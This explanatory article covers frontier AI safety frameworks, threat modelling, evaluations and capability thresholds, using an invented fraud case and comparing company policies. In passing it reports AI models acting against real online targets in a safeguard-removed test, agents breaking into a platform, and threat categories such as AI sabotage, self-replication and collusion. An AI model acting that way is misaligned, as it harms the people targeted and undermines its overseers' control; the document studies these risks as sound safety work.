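# Frontier AI evaluations, threat models and safety thresholds in public transparency reports

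## What frontier AI transparency reports are and what goes into them

A frontier AI transparency report is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model explains to readers outside the company what serious harm the model could contribute to, how the company tested for that, and what it did about the results. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time, so which models qualify changes from year to year. Companies that build them include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

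These reports address severe harms. Anthropic (2023), the first policy of this kind, covers only catastrophes on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and leaves bias, misinformation and privacy to other work. California's frontier AI law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

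Governments want these documents because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) compared them with the leaflets in medicine boxes and the nutrition labels on food. The comparison is a little generous, because any competent laboratory can check the sugar content of a biscuit, whereas the paper conceded that many properties of AI models had no accepted method of measurement yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence while companies keep control of their methods.

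### The documents

A developer usually publishes its safety framework first, often before the model it will apply to exists. The framework is its policy on which risks it tracks, what its thresholds are, and what it does when a model reaches one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts twelve companies with such a framework, of which Anthropic was the first. Companies rewrite their frameworks often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Published company policies* that lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and the middle of 2026.

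A model report, also called a system card or model card, covers one model and is usually published on the day of release. In 2023 Anthropic promised to publish one for each significant new model, describing its capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. The "transparency report" that California requires is a document of this kind, and a developer can meet the requirement by publishing a system card.

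A risk report is published periodically and covers a developer's models, including some that only its own staff use. Anthropic introduced the format in February 2026 and committed to publishing one every three to six months. Risk reports overlap with system cards, as Williams and Freund note, but they add an assessment of the overall risk and the company's reasons for going ahead. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, the chapter on misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) consists largely of eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. A list of limitations and an overall verdict follow. This format is close to the safety case used in other industries, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

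Some organisations also answer an international questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, about how they manage risk. Its questions are based on the 11 actions in a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The first round opened in February 2025 and produced 25 reports. The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May 2026 with more than 50 pledges to take part. The launch list included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as a Paris transport operator, an online clothes shop and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic or Google. The framework is deliberately open to a wide range of organisations, so the answers describe how they govern AI in general and give little information about how dangerous a given frontier model is.

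An incident report is the only one of these documents written in response to something that has already gone wrong. In California a developer files it with the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public sees only anonymised totals. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review commissioned by the UK government, recommends incident reporting as a way to gather more evidence, according to IISD, a sustainability research institute. Some companies also publish accounts of misuse voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic described, among other cases, a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards.

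### From threat model to publication

Most of these documents use the same chain of reasoning, which is easiest to follow through an invented example. Suppose a company called Larch is about to release a model, Larch 4, and its staff are worried about fraud.

They begin with a threat model, a specific account of how a model could lead to serious harm: who or what acts, by which steps, and with what result. In Larch's version a small gang with no technical skill uses the model to pose as a bank's security desk. It holds thousands of convincing conversations at once, talks customers out of their passwords and empties their accounts, at a cost of $200 million. (The actor need not be human. Anthropic's first policy also covered models that copy themselves and act without anyone's direction.)

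Next, before it has any results, Larch sets its limits. Its risk threshold, the most harm it will accept, is $10 million a year in expected losses. No test can measure next year's fraud in dollars, so Larch translates this limit into a capability threshold, a specified level of model ability at which it must strengthen its protections or stop. It sets this threshold at a tripling of a novice's success rate at this kind of fraud, and sets an early warning threshold at a doubling, to leave time to act. The UK government recommended lower "buffer" thresholds like this in 2023 because a developer could otherwise pass the capability threshold before its protections are in place.

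The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc if thresholds are not set in advance. A company that has already paid for a model and announced a launch date has a strong incentive to judge its test results acceptable. For the same reason, the UK government wanted thresholds tied to observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

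Larch next runs a capability evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do in an area relevant to the threat model. It recruits 60 volunteers with no experience of fraud. Thirty get a search engine, and the other thirty also get Larch 4 with its refusals switched off, since a determined criminal might find a way around them. Each volunteer tries to persuade a consenting test subject to reveal a dummy password. Five succeed with the search engine and 18 with the model. The ratio, 3.6, is Larch's measure of uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated baseline. Some months earlier, 11 of 30 volunteers had succeeded with an unfinished version of the model. That ratio of 2.2 passed the early warning threshold, so staff began work on protections. Between the two trials, they tracked a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for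 the level of risk. They used the model's score on 200 simulated phone calls, which cost little to run every week.

At 3.6, the model is over the capability threshold, so Larch adds safeguards, which are measures that reduce risk. It restores the refusals, installs a filter for mass impersonation, and checks the identity of customers who buy access in bulk. In a repeat of the trial, only six of the 30 volunteers succeed. Larch then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It had estimated a 20 percent chance of a $200 million fraud within a year without safeguards, an expected loss of $40 million. It now estimates a 2 percent chance, which reduces the expected loss to $4 million, within the limit.

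Suppose, though, that a rival's model is already on sale and that the chance of the same fraud would be 1.5 percent even without Larch 4. The marginal risk, which is what Larch 4 adds to the risk from other available models and tools, is then half a percentage point, or $1 million. The developer has to decide whether to compare the overall risk or the marginal risk with the threshold. In 2023, Anthropic measured risk against a baseline that included search engines and textbooks but excluded other companies' language models, on the ground that one developer's dangerous product does not excuse another's. That rule can require a careful company to withhold a model even when doing so would prevent very little harm. Including other companies' models in the baseline looks worse, because every developer can point to the others and the total risk can rise without anyone crossing a threshold. Anthropic's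 risk reports now assess both overall and marginal risk, which at least lets readers see which one the decision depends on.

Larch decides to release the model on its own servers and keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Its model report contains the threat model, the trial results, the safeguards and the reasons for release, but omits the scripts that fooled the most test subjects.

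The figures in this chain vary in quality. The 18 out of 30 is a measurement from a small sample, while the 20 percent and the 2 percent are judgments, and the case for release depends on the 2 percent. The trial also cannot reveal a danger that is missing from the threat model. In 2023, the UK government thought it unlikely that any fixed set of tests would reliably detect every identified risk, and it advised developers to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well.

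### How the practice began

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, came up with the idea of a scaling policy, as Anthropic acknowledged when it became the first major company to adopt one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The company modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level sets the precautions required for a given degree of dangerous capability. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2 and committed to pause if it became able to build stronger models before it could take the matching precautions. It acknowledged that the higher AI levels covered systems nobody had built, whereas even the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. It therefore defined level 3 and promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model.

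A few weeks later the UK government, which was about to host the first AI Safety Summit, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued *Emerging Processes* as a companion for people reading them. The first of its nine processes was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer would specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular mitigations at each one, assess the remaining risk afterwards, and be ready to pause if the mitigations were not in place. The paper presented the processes as options, and the government said it did not intend to make them mandatory.

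At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations committed to much of the menu by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China, among other places. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they set them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each was to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. They promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Separately, the UK government announced that 27 nations would work on shared risk thresholds.

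The promises were voluntary, and companies kept them unevenly. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index made after the French deadline, lists six signatories with no published framework, four of them from the original sixteen: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead. California's legislators gave this sort of unevenness as their reason for passing a law in September 2025, which includes a finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York enacted a similar law late that year and Illinois followed in July 2026, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Company frameworks also served as a foundation for the European Union's rules, according to Williams and Freund. They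 also record that Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026, which weakened the best-known voluntary promise while legal duties to disclose were growing.

### Who reads the reports

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should begin with the reader and the decision the reader has to make. Investors decide where to put money, governments decide what to regulate and how to enforce it, campaigners decide whose rights need defending, and researchers decide which safety problems to work on. One report will not serve them all. They point out that a benchmark score that helps a researcher or a customer is unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker. Allison-Hope and Wallace both come from sustainability reporting. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with its own draft recommendations on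 disclosure, and Allison-Hope has it as a client.

Their point fits the Larch case. A regulator would want the $4 million estimate with every assumption behind it, in a form that allows comparison with other developers. An outside researcher would care more about how the volunteer trial worked and whether the safeguards were on. A bank thinking of buying access would want to know how the model behaves in the bank's own service, which is why the UK government wanted developers to give such customers the information they need to run their own tests. Members of the public can check almost none of this, but they can use a plain statement of whether the company thinks the risk is acceptable and the name of whoever is responsible for that judgment.

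Regulators need some information that should not be made public. The UK government considered summary results of dangerous-capability tests suitable for publication, but not detailed techniques for eliciting those capabilities. California keeps confidential the summaries developers submit on the risks of using their own models internally.

Company staff are easy to overlook as an audience, but they may be the best placed to check a report because they can compare it with what they saw happen. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with its "regular-clearance" employees and gives staff an anonymous channel for flagging possible violations of its policy.

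The disclosure model that Allison-Hope and Wallace take from corporate reporting fits one group badly. In finance, the investor who reads the accounts is also the person who could lose money. In a fraud carried out with Larch 4, the bank's customers would lose their savings, but most of them will never open a system card, and they have no decision to make that one could inform. Regulators and outside researchers have to read system cards on their behalf, which is a reason to write for those two audiences even when investors and customers are the ones asking for disclosure.

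## How a threat model is built and turned into tests

Larch's staff started with a finished threat model: a gang, a fake security desk and emptied accounts. Real developers usually start with a much vaguer worry. They have to decide which harms to track, who might cause them and with what resources, and which steps lie between the model and the damage. Then they look for the step that stops most people today and pick a test that would show whether the model removes that obstacle.

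### Choosing which harms to track

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of a risk that belongs in a safety framework. The model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines already do. The damage would be severe and widespread, on the order of tens of billions of dollars. There is a credible way the harm could happen, even if it is improbable. The harm would happen too quickly to stop, or be impossible to reverse. The dollar figure is more than ten times the $1 billion in California's law, so a harm could count as catastrophic under that law and still fall below the Forum's threshold.

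Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses similar criteria, but a risk has to satisfy all four. The first is that someone must be able to describe a causal path to the harm and simulate at least one scenario along it. Meta therefore leaves a harm that nobody knows how to simulate off the main list, however large it might be, and puts it on a separate list for further research.

Different selection criteria produce different lists of risks. The Forum reports a growing consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Each Forum member covers at least two of them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas, including persuasion and manipulation, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. Persuasion would be hard to fit under Meta's requirement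 that the harm be immediate or irremediable, because opinions tend to shift slowly and can shift back.

### The actor, the steps and the obstacle

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define a scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). For cyberattacks, they rank actors on a five-level scale developed at RAND, a research organisation, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Combining their lists of actors, targets and vectors gave 560 possible scenarios. They dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favoured attacks that are common in the historical record, adding a few that AI might make possible for the first time. Using historical data grounds the selection in evidence, but also tilts it towards crimes that people can already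 commit without AI.

Murray and colleagues next lay out the steps by working backwards from the harm, much as engineers do in fault tree analysis, asking at each point what must already have happened. It is hard to decide how finely to divide the steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but each expert may picture a different way of carrying them out, so the combined estimates may not describe any attack that could take place. The team stops dividing once an expert can quantify each step. To check whether their reviewers were paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one expert in one field.

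Public catalogues of attack techniques help with this work but have gaps. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that many security teams use, and every one fitted a category. But the catalogue had no entry for an AI system running a whole operation without human intervention, the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous users.

Once the steps are written down, analysts look for the bottleneck, the step that defeats or delays most attackers. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and others that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources. Misidentifying the bottleneck can ruin an otherwise careful test. Larch's gang has to find customers, talk them out of their passwords, log in, and move the money before the bank freezes it, but Larch tested only the conversation step.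 Meta's framework includes a similar scam scenario and mentions that the need for manual effort currently limits moving and laundering money. If the same is true of Larch's gang, a model that triples the supply of passwords will leave it with passwords it cannot use. A model that was poor at conversation but good at laundering would pass Larch's test and do more damage.

### Matching a test to the obstacle

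The least demanding approach in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is to compare a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on, say, biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe to release, the developer can reasonably stop there. This works for small or specialised models but is little use for the most capable model yet built, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

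When a threat model identifies a bottleneck, the developer can test it directly. If experts believe that novices fail because they lack practical laboratory skill, the developer can test whether the AI model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. Poor performance by the AI model is reassuring only if the experts have identified the right bottleneck. A threat simulation depends less on the experts being right, because volunteers attempt a long stretch of the scenario with and without the AI model, but it costs far more and takes longer.

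Meta's cyber tests show how a threat model can shape the details of a test. The company begins with simple puzzles, each involving a single machine with few defences. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent of them in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and stops. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the model high-risk and moves on to harder tasks. One of these is breaking into a simulated corporate network with several machines, and the model reaches the high level if it does so from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms. The alarm condition comes from the threat scenario, in which the victim is a company with ordinary defences.

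### Two procedures side by side

The Forum's account and the Shanghai laboratory's cover much of the same ground in a different order.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Shanghai AI Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A possible catastrophe, a model capability, or preferably both | Deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability |
| Use of threat scenarios | To find tasks and bottlenecks worth testing | To set "yellow lines", which give early warning of unacceptable outcomes, the "red lines" |
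| Testing | Comparison with older models, then bottleneck tests, then simulation, as needed | Experiments in seven areas, drawing on 18 models from several developers |
| Outcome | Evidence for a developer's decision about safeguards | A green, yellow or red zone for each risk |

In the laboratory's scheme, the deployment environment is a separate question. This matters because a model with control of a company's servers can do very different damage from the same model confined to a chat window. The "threat source" can also be the model itself rather than a person, as in areas such as self-replication.

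The Forum surveyed its members' practice and published no results for particular models, while Shanghai AI Lab used its method to test models. In July 2025 it placed no model in the red zone, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Those findings are long out of date, because the strongest models it tested were from the same generation as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini.

Meta periodically repeats its threat modelling in workshops where its staff and outside specialists look for new catastrophic outcomes or new routes to known ones, and it designs new tests for whatever they find. For some risks, it says the group must include government officials because only they have the necessary knowledge. Meta also runs a threat-modelling exercise when a model has new capabilities or looks likely to contribute substantially to a known scenario, and usually another before deployment to judge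 the residual risk. It builds the system around outcomes because, it argues, catastrophes change less than model capabilities do, though it acknowledges that it cannot have anticipated every scenario.

### Key risk indicators

Larch's key risk indicator was its model's weekly score on simulated phone calls. Red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model), uplift studies and incident reports could also serve as indicators. But Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run cheaply on many models.

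A benchmark score can serve as a measure of risk only after someone connects it to a step in the threat model. Murray and colleagues do this by asking experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to that model could develop a given kind of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, first alone and then again after a discussion. The result is a rough curve from scores to probabilities, which depends on the experts' judgment throughout.

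They set three criteria for choosing a benchmark:

- It must be unsaturated, so that the best models still score well below the maximum and the test can tell them apart.
- The research community must accept it as a meaningful measure.
- Its tasks must be relevant to the steps in the risk scenario, as confirmed by specialists in the field.

In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues) applied these criteria to cyber benchmarks, with the following results for its four main candidates.

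| Test | Best result they recorded | Validation | Relevance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking-competition puzzles | About 93% | Several companies | Partial | Excluded as saturated |
| Simulated attack on a corporate network, 32 steps | 22 steps on average | Repeated UK government tests, no independent replication | High | Primary indicator |
| BountyBench | At most 5 of 47 tasks at the first attempt | One research team | Moderate, covers one phase of an attack | Secondary indicator |
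| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks on real vulnerabilities | About 20% | One public study | High | Candidate |

Cybench quickly became too easy for the best models, which score 93 percent on it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, it was one of two main indicators in the cyber risk models that accompanied Murray and colleagues' method in late 2025. It can still serve as the kind of first filter Meta uses, but the best models would pass it and need further testing.

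The network attack was also becoming less useful as a test by the time Anterola and colleagues chose it. Their figures show that two models released in April 2026 had completed all 32 steps, GPT-5.5 in two runs out of ten and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps is misleading because it suggests more room for improvement than there was. Six complete runs make 192 steps, so if the model averaged 22 over the same ten runs, the other four would have averaged only seven. The average may well come from an earlier round of testing, in which the model finished three times. Since models can already complete this attack, the test can now only show how often they succeed.

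The low scores on BountyBench and CyberGym are also questionable. The 2025 publications that Anterola and colleagues cite for the two benchmarks came out before either of those models existed. They also record that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on a subset of CyberGym in OpenAI's own test set-up, but they excluded this result because it was not produced independently. The comparison is poor because OpenAI used only a subset and ran it under different conditions, but the gap is wide enough to make 20 percent hard to accept as a current ceiling.

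The criteria can also conflict. A new test is likely to be unsaturated, but few people have had time to check it, and by the time they have, the best models may be close to the maximum score. Murray and colleagues judge acceptance by signs such as citations and leaderboards, whereas Anterola and colleagues ask for independent replication, which their own first choice lacks. Results also depend on test conditions. On the network attack, performance rose by up to 59 percent when models could process 100 million tokens (units of text) instead of 10 million, so two developers could report different results for equally capable models.

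### When the threat model is vague

The Shanghai laboratory's biology results show that test scores can be inconclusive without a detailed threat model. The researchers scored models on hazardous knowledge and on finding errors in laboratory procedures, but could not tell whether most models had crossed the early warning line. They wrote that they could not rule it out, and that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling. They also ran experiments on collusion between AI agents but assigned no risk zone, because the capability of a single model is not enough to determine that risk.

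Leaving the actor unstated causes a different confusion, because the same model can give dangerous help to some people and almost none to others. In February 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 under its stronger protections partly because of what individuals or small groups might do with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also judged that the model could not yet help well-resourced teams produce novel ones. Readers told only that the model had "high biology capability" could draw either conclusion.

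A precise threat model can still exclude the wrong things. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that Anthropic's scenario for misaligned AI concentrates on intentional harm and sets aside honest mistakes and sloppy work. He points to OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and, in his reading, did mostly incidental damage. He also doubts that ruling out eight listed pathways does much to rule out an unlisted ninth.

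### The dispute over cyber risk at Anthropic

The most disputed omission from Anthropic's policy is offensive cyber capability, which the OpenAI, Google and Meta frameworks all include. Anthropic came close to including it. In its 2024 policy, the company said cyber operations would "require significant investigation", as the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted at the time. In version 2.2, published in 2025, it described the danger and said the right threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four categories: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the company dropped cyber without settling the question it had deferred.

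In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that close attention to a few threats produces better safeguards than thin attention to many. It prioritises threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, where AI clearly adds to the danger and the scenario has some historical support. It also prioritises threats that give little early warning, since there may be no time to respond to them. It listed cyberattacks among the subjects of its threat intelligence work instead. Anthropic (2026) publishes case studies from that work, with estimates of how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of attacks.

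Cyber easily meets most of these criteria. It may fall short on severity, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, but that cost is spread over many incidents that societies have so far absorbed. Mowshowitz reports the argument for leaving cyber out as "insufficiently catastrophic on its own", and says he understands it but still finds the exclusion odd. Anthropic adds that it deals with statutory definitions, such as California's lower threshold, in separate compliance documents, so the omission does not mean it ignores cyber.

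Anthropic's own conduct is the best evidence that its August 2026 risk report should have assessed cyber risk separately. The report had no chapter, rating or threshold for cyber, yet cyber drove more of its changes than anything else, as the security blog rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The main cause was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, the models acted against real targets online, and 17 of the 19 separate actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", mainly because of these results. It had also held back the model's general release over its offensive cyber ability until new safeguards were ready.

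Critics of that arrangement have the stronger case, although one can defend it by treating cyber skill as a means to other harms, since an AI system trying to sabotage its developer would need it. A criminal who uses the model to attack a hospital still fits none of the four categories. A company that delays a release because of a risk evidently considers that risk serious, but without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell what would trigger the next delay or check whether one should have happened. OpenAI's framework gives them more information. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level the company had already defined publicly.

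### How much of a threat model to publish

Readers need the threat model to judge the tests, but an attacker could use parts of it as a plan. Meta publishes the outcomes it wants to prevent, the scenarios that might lead to them, and examples of the capabilities involved. It withholds the full sequence of steps and tasks within each scenario, and the complete list of capabilities, while it works out how to balance transparency against security.

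Readers can assess a test reasonably well if they know the type of actor, the resources assumed, the harm and, in general terms, which obstacle the test represents. A public report can sensibly leave out exactly where past attempts failed and how to get past that point, because readers do not need these details and an attacker would value them most. The bottleneck is hard to write about publicly because it is the reason for the test and also shows an attacker where to put the most effort.

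How much is safe to publish depends on the field. Meta gives pass rates and network conditions for its cyber tests, but describes its chemical and biological capability tests much more generally. This difference is justified because the stages of a network intrusion are already in public catalogues, which defenders use to find and fix weaknesses, while people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be fixed with a software patch.

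Some details are worth withholding because disclosing them would undermine a safeguard or a test. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring from the public version so that they would not end up in search results or future models' training data. Meta keeps some of its evaluations from the teams that train its models, since a model trained on the questions could score well without having the ability being tested.

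## Kinds of safety threshold and how companies word them

A safety threshold sets which test results call for action. Some developers try to limit the harm they will accept, but most describe an ability that a model should not have without extra protection. Companies that track the same danger can still disagree about what to compare the model with and what to do once it crosses the threshold.

### What a threshold can limit

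A risk threshold limits the harm itself. Larch, the invented company worried about fraud, set its limit at $10 million a year in expected losses. If the residual risk exceeds that limit, Larch has to strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. A company may still release a model that crosses it if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds for each danger it tracks. OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route. The company must have safeguards ready before it releases a model with a High capability. If the capability is Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

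An early warning threshold requires a company to investigate when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "alert thresholds", meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model reaches one, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards, but if the model is far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the alert came too early, but a company in a hurry could also do it to postpone work, so outsiders would want to know each time it happens. Shanghai AI Lab's yellow lines have the same purpose as alert thresholds.

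In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added "tracked capability levels", which are lower than its critical levels. They mark a smaller harm ("significant" instead of "severe") and require their own safeguards, so they are separate thresholds rather than early warnings.

A threshold on safeguards states how well the protections must work. Larch could have required that no more than seven of its 30 volunteers succeed with the safeguards on, and it would have met that threshold because six did. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want companies to pair such a threshold with one on capability. If a model reaches a stated level of danger, its protections must reach a stated level of effectiveness, and if they cannot, the company pauses.

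The clearest safeguard thresholds cover the security of model weights. For biological and cyber threats, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 on a scale developed at RAND, with extra protections against insiders and well-resourced outsiders. Companies are vaguer about protection against misuse. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first ones it installed, but readers learn little from this unless they know how robust those were. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether 91.5 percent is enough.

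A few thresholds depend on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

### Why most thresholds describe capabilities

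Risk thresholds limit the risk of harm from a model. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung regard them as more principled than capability thresholds because they set the acceptable level of risk directly. One of their examples is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. However, nobody can yet estimate these likelihoods reliably.

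They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. They also think regulators should explore setting risk thresholds, because regulators are the most legitimate bodies to do so. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part in decisions about models.

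Larch's case for release, for example, depended on a guess that the chance of a $200 million fraud had fallen to 2 percent. If it had guessed 6 percent, the expected loss would have been $12 million, which is over the limit. No experiment would settle which guess was better, so a company can adjust such a guess much more easily than it can adjust the number of volunteers who succeeded.

Setting a capability threshold still requires guesswork, because someone at Larch had to decide that a tripling of novices' success corresponded to $10 million. But Larch made that guess before it had a finished model to sell, and anyone who disagrees can say so in advance.

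Most companies have adopted capability thresholds without first stating a risk threshold. All twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues graded scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Companies commonly state how severe a harm would be without giving a probability. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition does not include a probability above which the company has to act.

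OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. The harms it covers include any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its middle and top tiers for biological weapons repeat the High and Critical wordings of the *Preparedness Framework* almost exactly. The company therefore uses the same capability descriptions for two definitions of harm whose dollar figures differ more than a hundredfold. This suggests that OpenAI did not derive the wording from either figure, though the reuse could be defensible, since a model that helps with a small attack may also help with a large one.

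### Biological weapons in four frameworks

Biological weapons are the best subject for a comparison, because Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's current wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Google DeepMind's from version 3.1, published in April 2026, and Meta's from its second version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and is due for revision. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, says the company is still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

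| Threshold | Capability or outcome | Actor | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help in obtaining and using a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None stated | Keep existing filters, access controls and security at least as strong |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a weapon with effects like COVID-19 or worse | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
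| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Misuse safeguards before release, and stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the production cycle without people | An expert, or the model with suitable equipment | None stated | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
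| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Judge residual risk acceptable before release |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | The same, with a safety case and security level 2+ |
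| Meta, High | Release could substantially contribute to any listed scenario, from known medium-impact weapons to novel ones | Small low-skilled groups up to well-resourced experts | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |

OpenAI's High threshold concerns the help a person receives, so a trial with volunteers could come close to measuring it directly. Google DeepMind's levels include the resulting harm, so its staff must also estimate how much damage the extra help would cause. That is hard to measure, which led Koessler and her co-authors to prefer capability thresholds. Meta also starts from outcomes, as does Shanghai AI Lab with its red lines. Because the Shanghai scheme also considers where a model is deployed, a developer might have to reassess an unchanged model after a customer connects it to new equipment.

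Companies that state a baseline either fix it in the past or exclude generative AI altogether. A novice in 2026 can get help from many chatbots, and a model that would have looked alarming in 2021 could show almost no uplift when tested against them. Testing against a fixed baseline includes that accumulated progress in the result. But a fixed baseline gets harder to use every year, because testers have to find volunteers who can work as people did before such tools were common.

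### One model, several verdicts

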